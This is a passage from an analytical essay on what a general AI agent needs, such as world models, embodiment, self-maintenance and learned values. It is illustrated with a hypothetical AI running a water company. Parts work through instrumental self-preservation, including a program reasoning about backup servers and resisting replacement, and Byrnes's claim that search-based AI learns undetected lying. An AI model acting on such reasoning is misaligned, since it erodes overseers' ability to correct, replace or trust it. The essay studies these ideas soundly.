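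An aeroplane differs from a bird in its material, its source of power and most of its body, but both need wings that produce lift and a way to bank. The analogy suggests that an AGI could be built without neurons, but it doesn't show whether an AGI could also do without learned values or curiosity, as an aeroplane does without feathers, or would need them as an aeroplane needs lift. Engineers could work out which features of a bird were necessary for flight because they had a good theory of lift, but nobody has an equally useful theory of what it takes to run a company.

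The comparison also sets a low standard, because an aeroplane only has to fly. It can't find its own food, repair a wing or raise a replacement. Deep Blue was similarly limited, since it played chess better than any human but did nothing else. The water program, by contrast, would have to do nearly everything a founder and staff do.

### What a general agent must know

A theorem gives better evidence about one ingredient, the world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate predictive model of its environment. This contradicts a hope that goes back to Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 1991 that the world is its own best model. He thought agents could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without representing the world internally.

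The theorem's environment has a finite number of states. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. It receives a goal instead of a reward, and chooses its actions according to the goal and what has happened so far, without randomising.

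A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A larger goal can require several simple goals in order, or let the agent choose between alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

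The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, its policy $\pi$ must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy:

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

Here $P(\psi \mid \pi)$ is the probability that the agent achieves the goal, and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this robot must succeed at least 60% of the time. The bound concerns only competence, so the agent doesn't have to obey the axioms of expected utility theory and can have any architecture or training.

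### Learning about a pump from an agent's choices

The proof shows how to recover the probabilities by giving the agent carefully chosen goals and watching what it does first. Suppose one of the water company's pumps starts 70% of the time when someone presses its switch. An investigator doesn't know this figure but can give goals to the agent that runs the pump.

The investigator offers two ways to succeed. The agent can open the left valve, and then the pump must start at most $k$ times in the next ten attempts. Or it can open the right valve, and then the pump must start more than $k$ times. The valves don't affect the pump, so opening one just commits the agent to that alternative. The best choice is whichever result is likelier:

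| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ starts | Chance of more than $k$ starts | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right valve |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right valve |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left valve |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left valve |

A perfect agent switches from the right valve to the left at $k = 7$, so the investigator estimates the pump's reliability as 7/10. The investigator can learn this from the agent's first action, without anyone starting the pump. If the pump started only 40% of the time, the agent would switch at $k = 4$. An agent with no information about the pump couldn't reliably switch at the right value of $k$.

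A less competent agent gives a rougher estimate. With $\delta = 0.5$, it must still choose the right valve up to $k = 5$ and the left valve from $k = 8$, but it may choose either at 6 and 7. The investigator's estimate could then be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Repeating the test for every state, action and next state gives a model of the whole environment. Let $p$ be one of the true probabilities and $\hat p$ the investigator's estimate of it. Richens and colleagues prove that

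$$|\hat p-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21. Opening the valve is the first step, and each attempt adds two more: going to the switch and pressing it, then getting a particular result. If the agent is perfect, the error for this pump is at most about 0.14.

The bound tightens as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals with a thousand attempts would reveal the pump's reliability to within 0.05.

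The bound is loose for rare events. If a fault has a probability of 0.001 and the agent is perfect at goals with a hundred attempts, the bound still allows an error of 0.003, three times the probability. An agent can therefore be very capable by this definition and know almost nothing about a rare flood that would ruin the company.

The result also doesn't apply to myopic agents, which care only about the next state. Suppose such an agent wants a tank to be full at the next step and has two pumps. It only needs to know which pump is likelier to fill the tank, so it uses the left pump whether the chances for left and right are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices give no useful bounds on the probabilities.

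They also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals however much data they trained it on, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The models they recovered were still accurate on average, and improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result doesn't require the agent to be competent at every goal, although the environment was tiny.

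### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

The water company never sees the full state of the world, and its program might make some choices at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

For agents that randomise, $\delta$ must be less than 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose a valve always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even if it knows nothing about the pump. If $\delta$ is below 1/2, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever one is much likelier than the other. In one of Cifuentes's examples, where the true probability is 0.35, there are 20 attempts and $\delta$ is 0.2, the investigator's estimate is between 0.25 and 0.35.

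Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The investigator could ask the agent to choose between several starts in a row and a single failure. For the pump that starts 70% of the time, the chance of three starts in a row is 0.34, the chance of four is 0.24, and the chance of one failure is 0.3. A perfect agent therefore chooses three starts over one failure, but one failure over four starts. Only a reliability between about 0.68 and 0.72 fits both choices.

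The extension to hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that these goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the switch as often as it needs to. The only real decision is the first one. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can succeed without finding out that it has. If they referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent that couldn't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing how its world works.

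Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if the agent had to act quickly. This matters for the water company, which has a 2060 deadline and can't search at random until it finds a customer. The extension shows that randomness and hidden information don't by themselves let an agent avoid modelling its world, but the proof relies on goals very different from a company's.

### What a builder can't leave out

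An explicit maximiser has a world model by definition, so the theorem adds no requirement to the water program as first described. It matters more to someone who hopes to train a large set of habits instead of a world model. If those habits work for enough goals, they contain the information needed to predict the world anyway. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment.

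A company that has to survive until 2060 may need to know even more, because its environment will change. In an earlier paper, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent which can adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned what causes what. Suppose water pressure and pump speed rise and fall together. An agent can pursue goals under present conditions by knowing how each action affects them. If engineers replace the pump, the agent may also need to know which one causes the other to change.

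The theorem does not require the agent to have a separate part that stores the model. The investigator can calculate the model from the agent's choices even if the agent does not represent the pump's reliability as a number anywhere. A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, although it would have no planner and nothing like a cortex. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

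They also say that the agent must have learned its model, but the mathematics doesn't depend on where the model came from. If an engineer had typed 0.7 into the program, the agent's choices would reveal the pump's reliability just as well. The need for learning comes from the separate practical claim that nobody could write the whole model by hand. That claim is very plausible, but it doesn't require the brain's learning algorithm.

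The theorem also doesn't require the agent to have drives or emotions, since somebody else supplies its goals and it only has to be good at achieving them. The agent differs in this way from an animal and from the water program, which has one objective that nobody can replace. An investigator couldn't carry out the valve test on a program that couldn't be given any goal except delivering water. But the water program would have to achieve many smaller goals along the way, such as getting a loan or finding a supplier, and any part of it that could handle a wide enough range of them would need much the same knowledge as the theorem's agent.

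## Whether an agent needs a body or a life to maintain

The agent in that theorem has no body and gets its goals from somebody else. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt that such a thing could be intelligent, or that it could really have goals. Their doubts rest on three separate claims:

1. An agent becomes skilled only by sensing and acting in the world.
2. An agent's symbols mean something only if they are connected to things in the world.
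3. Only a system that has to keep itself alive has goals of its own.

The claim that an agent needs a body is separate from the claim that it needs a life to maintain, though people often conflate them. A warehouse robot senses and acts, and its map refers to real shelves, but it doesn't have to keep itself alive. Someone could deny that the robot has goals of its own without doubting that it is good at stacking shelves.

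### Skill that comes from contact with the world

Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model was an answer to the frame problem, which Froese and Ziemke (2009) discuss in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. A program that reasons from stored facts has to work out which of them matter now and which have changed since it last checked, and in the real world the number of facts is practically unlimited. A robot in a tight loop of sensing and moving avoids much of this work because it can look again instead of updating a stored description.

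This method works well for a robot that has to avoid walls. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that nobody had convincingly scaled it up to the higher-level tasks that traditional AI worked on. The water company can't observe a drought in 2045, so it has to predict one.

A more modest claim is that an agent must act and observe the results to learn what causes what. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) accepts this but points out that the actions and results can be entirely digital. The water program can send a supplier an offer, read the reply, and learn how suppliers respond to offers. The agent may not need to do all the acting itself, since Dreamer 4 learned a lot from recordings of human players' actions and their results.

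Physical knowledge is harder to get this way. Chess and mathematics are easy for computers, but grasping a cup is hard, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. Ma and Narayanan argue that a system could learn physics from pictures and sound, given enough data and computing power. But they concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. They also expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because it is hard to build a simulated world that is rich and consistent enough.

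These are large concessions for anyone trying to build a robot plumber. They matter less for the water company, which can employ people who know what a stuck valve feels like. The company still has to know enough to hire the right people and notice when they are wrong.

### Meaning without a body

The water program's records might contain the line "reservoir 4: 62%". In 1990, Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of what connects a symbol like this to the thing it stands for, so that it is more than a string of characters the program manipulates by rules. Some people think that only a body can provide this connection, which is called grounding.

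Ma and Narayanan disagree. They collect five published definitions of intelligence and argue that an agent satisfies all of them if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They say all of these abilities except prediction require grounding. Language models predict text very well from its statistics alone, but an agent can't be motivated unless something marks some states of its environment as better than others, and it can't learn about causes unless its environment responds consistently to what it does. A digital environment can provide both. For the water program, a sensor in the reservoir and a pump that responds to commands would connect the line in the records to the water.

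One example is a language model that runs on a server and has to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It sells code fixes and small software tools, compares how much each line of work brings in, and expands the ones that earn the most. A cooperative human transfers money and helps the model get past websites that block bots, but all the ideas come from the model.

The program can rely on a human's body because a company is allowed to have employees. This reliance would be a serious problem only if the question were whether intelligence could exist in a world without bodies. The bigger weakness is that Ma and Narayanan assume the agent is "implemented optimally" and has practically free computation. The example therefore makes it plausible that the task doesn't require the agent to have a body, but doesn't show that anyone could build the agent.

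By contrast, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, think that language models need embodiment, as well as symbol grounding, causal reasoning and memory, to reach human-level general intelligence. Their definition of embodiment includes not only sensors and motors but also the ability to feel sensations and have subjective experiences. They introduce these requirements as features that make human intelligence robust and flexible. That is a reason to expect the features to help, but it doesn't show that they are necessary.

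The third claim is about feelings, consciousness and the ability to set new goals, all of which Ma and Narayanan exclude from their definition of intelligence. They say an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

### Why a living thing might have goals of its own

A thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on when the room gets colder, but it would work just as well at 5°C. Only the person who set the dial wants the room to be at 20°C. Froese and Ziemke think the same is true of robots. They discuss a robot whose behaviour depends partly on two inputs labelled hunger and thirst. In their view, it is at best a metaphor to say that this robot wants a drink, because the labels mean something only to the people who wrote them. A more elaborate system of values would only complicate the connection between its sensors and motors.

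What do animals have that the robot lacks? The enactive approach in cognitive science, which treats the mind as an outgrowth of the way living things maintain themselves, gives an answer that goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas:

1. A machine still exists when it is switched off. An organism exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself, mainly through metabolism.
2. This rebuilding can fail at any time, so the organism's existence is precarious.
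3. Some events therefore help the organism to continue and others threaten it. They are good or bad for the organism itself, whatever an observer thinks of them.
4. An organism that seeks the good ones and avoids the bad ones is pursuing goals that come from its own way of existing.
5. Nothing is good or bad for a machine in this sense, so its goals belong to whoever designed or uses it.

The first two steps describe organisms well, even if some machines also wear out. The step from there to purposes is more doubtful. *Living systems* objects that the dynamics between organisms and their environments do not justify the enactivists' talk of purposes. A cell might keep going under some conditions and fall apart under others, and showing that the outcome matters to the cell requires further argument. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that their claim doesn't strictly follow from the argument,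 and they ask readers to judge it by how well it makes sense of life and mind as a whole.

Some of an agent's goals also don't serve its survival. People go on hunger strike, and founders ruin their health for their companies. These goals seem to be their own, although pursuing them makes survival less likely. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, say only that self-maintenance provides the most basic standard of right and wrong action. But if people can acquire goals of their own that don't serve survival, an enactivist has to explain why a machine couldn't acquire goals without first having the goal of surviving.

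### The argument in its current form

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) try to make this argument testable by biologists. They start from organisational closure, which means a system produces and maintains the parts that control its own processes. In a cell, for example, enzymes control the chemical reactions, and those reactions help to make new enzymes. Each part works for a limited time and the cell has to replace it before it fails, so the cell has to keep achieving closure.

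They separate four conditions that earlier writers often merged. An autonomous system regenerates the parts it depends on. A goal-directed system also tends to return to conditions in which it can survive. An agent does not only recover from disturbances but also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings based on what might happen, using sensors and controls that it maintains itself. An open-ended system can also change what it senses and what it can do. A thermostat is not an agent because somebody else chose its sensor, switch and target. Synthetic vesicles that grow and reproduce are not agents either, because they show little sign of anticipating anything.

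López-Díaz and Gershenson propose several measures, including a Semantic Closure Index. It considers the "interpreters" in a system, the parts that turn signals into consequences:

$$SCI = \frac{\sum_i W_i\,m_i\,f_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Here $W_i$ is how much interpreter $i$ matters to the system's survival, $m_i$ is 1 if the system itself maintains that interpreter and 0 if not, and $f_i$ is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts what the system senses or controls.

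Suppose the water program relies on flow meters (weight 5), purchased software that reads invoices (weight 3) and a forecasting tool (weight 2). Disturbing any of them would cause trouble, so each $f_i$ is 1. The company's engineers repair the meters, an outside firm updates the invoice software, and the program itself rewrites the forecasting tool. If the system is the program alone, it maintains only the forecasting tool and scores 2/10 = 0.2. If the system is the whole company, including its engineers, the score rises to (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, although the villages receive the same amount of water.

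López-Díaz and Gershenson require investigators to state where they draw the boundary and to check whether other plausible boundaries give the same result. This wouldn't settle the matter for a company, which is partly a machine and partly living people. But the example does show that the index depends on who maintains the parts, so a program could raise its score by taking over its own repairs without becoming any better at supplying water.

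### A claim about ability, or about the word "agent"

López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a machine can be very skilled without being an agent in their sense. In their view, current AI systems may do a task impressively but have no stake in the result and play no part in building the equipment that gives their signals meaning. They also think a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it had the right organisation. They say people can't yet build machines organised like living bodies, but they present this as a claim about design, not a proof that it is impossible.

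Froese and Ziemke mainly want AI to help explain natural minds, and they say that the missing features might not matter to an engineer. They do mention a practical worry from Brooks, who observed in the late 1990s that animals were still much more robust and flexible than robots, and suggested that researchers had perhaps missed some general truth about living systems. If self-maintenance were what researchers had missed, machines without it would be less capable. But too little computing power or poor learning methods could also explain why robots lagged behind.

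Jaeger and colleagues go further, saying that only organisms are true agents and that algorithms can't identify or solve problems that their rules don't already contain, "explicitly or implicitly". They say an algorithm operates in a small world, where someone has already defined every problem, while an organism faces a large world of vague and misleading cues and has to work out what is relevant before it can reason at all. They think that nothing can be relevant to a system that doesn't want anything, and that real motivation can only come from being fragile and mortal.

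If they are right, a program couldn't run the water company, however much computing power it had. But how much their claim rules out depends on what "implicitly" means. AlphaZero's rules implicitly contain every chess position, yet it found strong moves in positions that no programmer had considered. If a general learning method implicitly contains everything it could learn from the world, the limit might exclude very little. If it doesn't, the claim is a prediction about what learning programs can do, and needs evidence from their performance. Mumuni and Mumuni think language models have serious limitations, but still consider it beyond doubt that these models can solve a wide range of complex problems.

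The argument about wanting is also weaker than it looks, because relevance requires a goal but doesn't obviously require one that belongs to the system in the enactive sense. A letter about water rights is relevant to the company because it affects how much water the company can deliver, whether the goal of delivering water came from an engineer or from the program's own needs. A mortal program would still face the hard prediction and search problem of finding the one important letter among ten thousand.

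Jaeger and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms work out what is relevant. Even if this is true, a program might work out what is relevant well enough in another way. They distinguish approximating a process with a computer from claiming that the process is a computation, and someone building an agent needs only a good enough approximation.

### Could mortality make an agent better?

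In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make a different case for building vulnerable machines. They argue that vulnerability and mortality would help an agent cope with new situations and care about others. Damasio, who proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, is a co-author.

Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent embodied if its sensors, its motors and its way of choosing actions are part of the environment, so that events can change or damage them. An agent is mortal if it can enter a terminal state, from which it cannot recover by any action of its own. To avoid such states for a long time, it needs homeostasis, which means staying within the limits in which it can function. It also benefits from keeping many options open (empowerment, in Cannell's sense). To do this in a changing world, it has to learn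 what causes what, rather than memorise which action fits which situation. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect this to help it generalise.

An agent has reason to care about other agents because they can expand or limit its options. If its future depends on theirs, it benefits from keeping them healthy and able to act. On this account, an agent may also begin to treat a reliable partner almost as part of itself, because it can predict and coordinate with the partner much as it does with its own body.

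The experimental support comes from reinforcement learning. Homeostatic agents try to keep internal quantities, such as energy, close to set levels. Those that used these internal states to select between policies did better than standard designs, and the advantage grew in more complex environments. Other agents maximised the variety of their future actions and states instead of an external reward. They went straight to food when their energy was low and explored when it wasn't. When such an agent's calculation included the states of a "pet", it gave up some of its freedom to let the pet move more.

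The most directly relevant experiment on care counts against the strongest version of the argument. Pairs of agents had to maintain homeostasis to survive, and they helped each other only when the partner's needs also counted in their own drive, not when they could merely observe the partner's condition. Being mortal and knowing that a partner was in trouble were therefore not enough. Christov-Moore and colleagues see this as support for the idea of a self that expands to include others. But making a partner's hunger count in an agent's drive is much the same as writing the partner's welfare into a utility function.

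The theoretical argument for care also depends on how much the agents need each other. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent could gain options by restricting others, though they think this often backfires in the long run. It is less likely to backfire for an agent much more powerful than its neighbours. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being switched off.

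Their definitions don't require a living body. They consider even ordinary simulated learners slightly embodied, and suggest simulations in which sensors wear out or an energy store runs down. By this standard, the water program is already somewhat embodied, because a flood can destroy its server, and it is mortal if nobody keeps a copy.

### Survival as a means to something else

Ma and Narayanan regard survival as one difficult long-term goal among others. Animals had to become intelligent to survive in a complicated world, but Ma and Narayanan think another sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex environment could require just as much intelligence. They think the physical world's detail and constant change matter more than its being physical.

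Omohundro's argument about self-preservation implies that a designer doesn't have to make survival part of an agent's goal or give the agent a fear of death. An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep running, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it has stopped.

Suppose the water program delivers 10 million litres in every year that it survives, and nobody will continue its work if it fails. If it survives each year with probability $p$, the number of litres it can expect to deliver over the next $T$ years, in millions, is

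$$10\sum_{t=1}^{T} p^t = 10\,\frac{p\,(1-p^T)}{1-p}$$

Each year it has a 5% chance of a server failure that would end it permanently. A second server in another city would reduce this to 1% but cost as much as delivering 20 million litres.

| Years the program looks ahead | Expected litres with one server (millions) | Expected litres with two servers (millions) | Gain before cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
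| 1 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 76 | 95 | 18 |
| 30 | 149 | 258 | 108 |

A program that looks 30 years ahead buys the second server because it expects to deliver 88 million more litres of water, even after paying for the server. One that looks ten years ahead doesn't, because it would expect to deliver slightly less. The purchase increases expected deliveries once the program looks at least 11 years ahead. The gains are calculated from unrounded totals. The utility function doesn't include the program or its server, so the program values survival only because it can then deliver more water.

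The agents that maximised variety are a real, if simple, example of the same effect. They had no reward for staying alive, but they avoided dying because a dead agent has no variety in its future.

### Can this motive replace homeostasis?

A maximiser protects itself only if it looks far enough ahead, knows that it can fail, and can act to prevent failure. AIXI has trouble with the second condition because its definition places it outside the world it models. An animal doesn't need to understand death to protect itself, because hunger makes it eat.

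The difference matters most early on, because a program can't learn by trial and error to avoid a mistake that would end it permanently. Engineers could let it fail repeatedly in a simulation, teach it from records of other companies, or build in an alarm for low funds, which would be a simple innate drive. Once the program had learned enough, its value function could serve much the same purpose as the alarm, since its estimate of future litres would fall whenever the bank balance became dangerously low. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that pleasant and unpleasant feelings reflect predicted changes in an organism's ability to keep going. A falling estimate would give the water program similar information, whether or not it felt anything.

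The two motives also lead to different choices when survival and the goal conflict. Suppose that, once the program has two servers, its owners offer to replace it with one that would deliver 12 million litres a year at the same 1% risk. Over 30 years, this would raise the expected total from 258 million to 309 million litres. The old program would help the owners switch it off, provided it trusted them to run the new one. A system that valued its own survival above everything else would refuse. But the water program would have a reason to resist being replaced by a program that made bricks, because nobody would then deliver the water.

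Derived self-preservation can therefore serve much of the practical function of homeostasis in animals, at least in a program that already has a lot of information about its world. But it can't explain why a goal belongs to the program. In the enactive account, an organism's need to survive comes first and makes its other goals its own. The water program preserves itself only because that helps it deliver water, so self-preservation can't be what makes delivering water its own goal. Froese and Ziemke could accept every number in the table and still hold that the goal belongs only to the engineers.

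## Language models, which learned from human behaviour

Someone starting the water company today would probably begin with a large language model. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The network can then write by repeatedly adding a likely next token. In post-training, the developers use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people like or that pass an automatic check, such as a program that passes its tests. The resulting model can draft a contract, fix software and plan a budget, although nobody has written a utility function for it or programmed it to search for the best action.

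### Two explanations for an impressive feat

An AI that runs a company for years has to take a long series of actions that would almost never arise by chance, so something must explain how it finds them. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice.

One way for an AI to choose actions is consequentialism. The AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning both work this way, and the water program as first described is a pure case. The other way is imitative learning, in which developers train the AI to predict what a skilled human would do in many situations, and the AI then does that.

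Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their abilities from imitation. He supports this in *Foom & Doom 2* with a partly invented example in which someone asks a model for a difficult mathematical proof. The last column converts his numbers into bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | $10^{-50}$ | |
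| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining provides about 95% of the gain in this example, a little less than Byrnes's overall estimate of 99%. But a builder couldn't leave out the last eight bits, because they turn a model that finds one proof in a thousand into one that finds nearly one in three.

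Byrnes also argues that post-training changes the network much less than pretraining does, so it mostly selects among behaviours the network has already learned. He adds that this might change if developers use much more reinforcement learning.

Byrnes concludes that AI can reach superintelligence in only two ways. Either language models keep relying on imitation, never get far beyond what humans have written, and a different kind of AI overtakes them, or someone modifies them to use the full power of consequentialism. He expects the first. In both cases the resulting machine finds its actions by searching for whatever achieves its objective, which he thinks makes it ruthless by default. An objective such as "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying", because a search will find lies that nobody detects.

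Commenters disagree about whether there are only two explanations. One defends the list, arguing that researchers have worked on the problem for decades and have no third method that works. Another points out that people learn a lot from observations that happen to surprise them, which is neither imitation nor a search for ways to get what they want.

The two explanations can also apply to the same system, because imitation is a way of acquiring a skill and consequentialism is a way of choosing actions. A network that learned to predict what good planners do might have learned to plan, so even a skill learned entirely by imitation could involve a search for the best action.

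### The sealed box

Byrnes tests the limits of imitation by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would invent new sciences and technologies, each building on earlier ones. Humans did this between 30,000 BC and today, with much the same brains throughout and nobody outside to supply training data.

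Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not do it. He argues as follows:

1. The models would have to store what they discovered, either in their context window, which is the text they can read while working, or in their weights, which are the adjustable numbers that training changes.
2. The context window wouldn't be enough, because models struggle with a large body of connected ideas that is unlike anything in their training data.
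3. The models' weights would therefore have to keep changing, and something would have to select which new ideas to train on.
4. If the models simply kept whatever seemed right to them, their errors would build up.
5. The selection therefore needs some test of success, which amounts to an objective. As the centuries passed, the effect of this objective would swamp whatever the models had learned from human text.

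A lot depends on the fourth step. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes discusses people's ability to tell whether ideas are consistent and make sense. A model with enough of this ability might reject most of its own bad ideas without an external test, at least in mathematics, where a contradiction reveals a mistake. This ability would be less useful for working out why customers leave.

Unlike the sealed box in Byrnes's test, the water company receives bills, court judgments and meter readings, and it can hire engineers and read about other people's inventions. A language model could therefore fail the test and still run the company. But over several decades, it would still have to select which lessons to keep, and the obvious criterion is whether they helped to deliver more water. If engineers kept training it on whatever raised deliveries, they could gradually turn an imitator of human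 managers into something much closer to a maximiser.

### Could a model imitate discovery itself?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that humans invented writing, so a perfect imitator of humans could invent it too. The commenter argues that Byrnes has described language models that are bad at imitating people, not a limit on imitation.

Byrnes replies with a narrower claim. Suppose a model is trained on the diaries of a thousand people who each spent a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks it would learn to imitate a person before or after that month, including the usual beginners' mistakes, but wouldn't learn how people get from one state to the other well enough to do the same with a subject nobody has invented yet.

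He explains why in the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. A model produces each token by passing its text through a fixed number of processing steps, called layers. Suppose developers train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices, which in turn require other concepts. Byrnes thinks there aren't enough layers to build all this up from nothing, and the model has to start again for every token because its weights haven't changed. A human student would take weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, so she would gradually come to understand the textbook. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't go beyond the textbooks to solve new problems. As far as he knows, nobody has done the experiment.

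Another participant answers that the model can write notes. It can put what its later layers work out into words, which its early layers can use at the next step. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that suit its own way of processing text, and to try a different explanation when one doesn't help. Byrnes replies that such notes are just more textbook material, so if no textbook can explain eigenvectors to the model within one pass, notes can't either.

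This reply is strong if understanding a new concept takes more consecutive steps than the model has layers, but weaker if a good summary can shorten those steps, as the chess phrase "a weak back rank" shortens an analysis of many moves. The participant who defends notes agrees that current models are bad at this. He also suggests that a machine could automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because it has already learned so much in training. The same might be true of running a water company, which mostly requires applying existing law, engineering and accounting to new circumstances.

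Another of Byrnes's critics accepts that a model will need consequentialism but denies that it will become ruthless. This critic thinks developers can train a model to have a decent character and keep reinforcing it, much as people learn new things in the light of the values they already have. Suppose the water company's engineers give the model a fifth as much new training each year as it received in pretraining. From 2026 to 2060, pretraining's share of all its training would fall to about 13%. But if a quarter of each year's training were about character, character would remain a quarter of all the new training. Whether that would be enough depends on what happens when character and deliveries conflict, which the shares alone don't show.

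A model trained this way might plan very effectively without being the maximiser in the original example. It would balance several concerns case by case, and new experience could change how it weighs them.

### Results from 2026

Byrnes made these arguments in February and March 2026, and language models have improved a lot since then. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

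METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and it described its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. In March it also corrected its method, which lowered its earlier values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks come mostly from software work. Succeeding half the time also isn't enough for a long project. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and the model couldn't recover from a failure, it would finish about one project in a thousand. This estimate is too pessimistic because real agents can notice some of their mistakes and try again, but a company that lasts until 2060 needs such recovery far more than a two-day task does.

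ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of dealing with something new. Players have to work out the rules of small interactive games for themselves. Humans can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context window.

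The lower score is the one to compare with other models' scores. The gap between the two scores suggests that better handling of the context window can greatly improve how well a model copes with unfamiliar rules. This gives some support to people who expect notes to partly substitute for learning. But a small game requires far fewer connected concepts than linear algebra does, and the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is an AGI.

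On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. According to The Next Web (October 2026), the collection includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, for one special class of objects.

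If most of these results hold up, it will be hard to argue that language models only rearrange what humans have proved. But Byrnes's claim is about new concepts as well as new proofs. In March he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that anyone will build a new field on it. The best evidence against Byrnes would be a series of manuscripts in which later ones depend on ideas the model introduced in earlier ones. Counting manuscripts or Lean proofs doesn't show whether this has happened.

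Models have done worse where success is harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but the contrast with mathematics is what we would expect if reinforcement learning works best with a reliable checker. A judge's reaction to a lawsuit, like the quality of a research paper, is harder to check than a Lean proof.

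These results make Byrnes's pessimism about language models less convincing than it was in February. His division between imitation and consequentialism may still be right, because he allowed that developers might get further by adding more consequentialism. The scores don't show how much of a model's success came from human text and how much from reinforcement learning.

### Do language models have utility functions?

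A model can be very capable without being a maximiser, so researchers have also studied what language models choose. If a model's preferences were coherent, an observer could at least describe it as maximising a utility function.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and fitted a random utility model, in which every outcome has an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. To predict the choice between outcomes 1 and 2, they scaled the difference between the averages:

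$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

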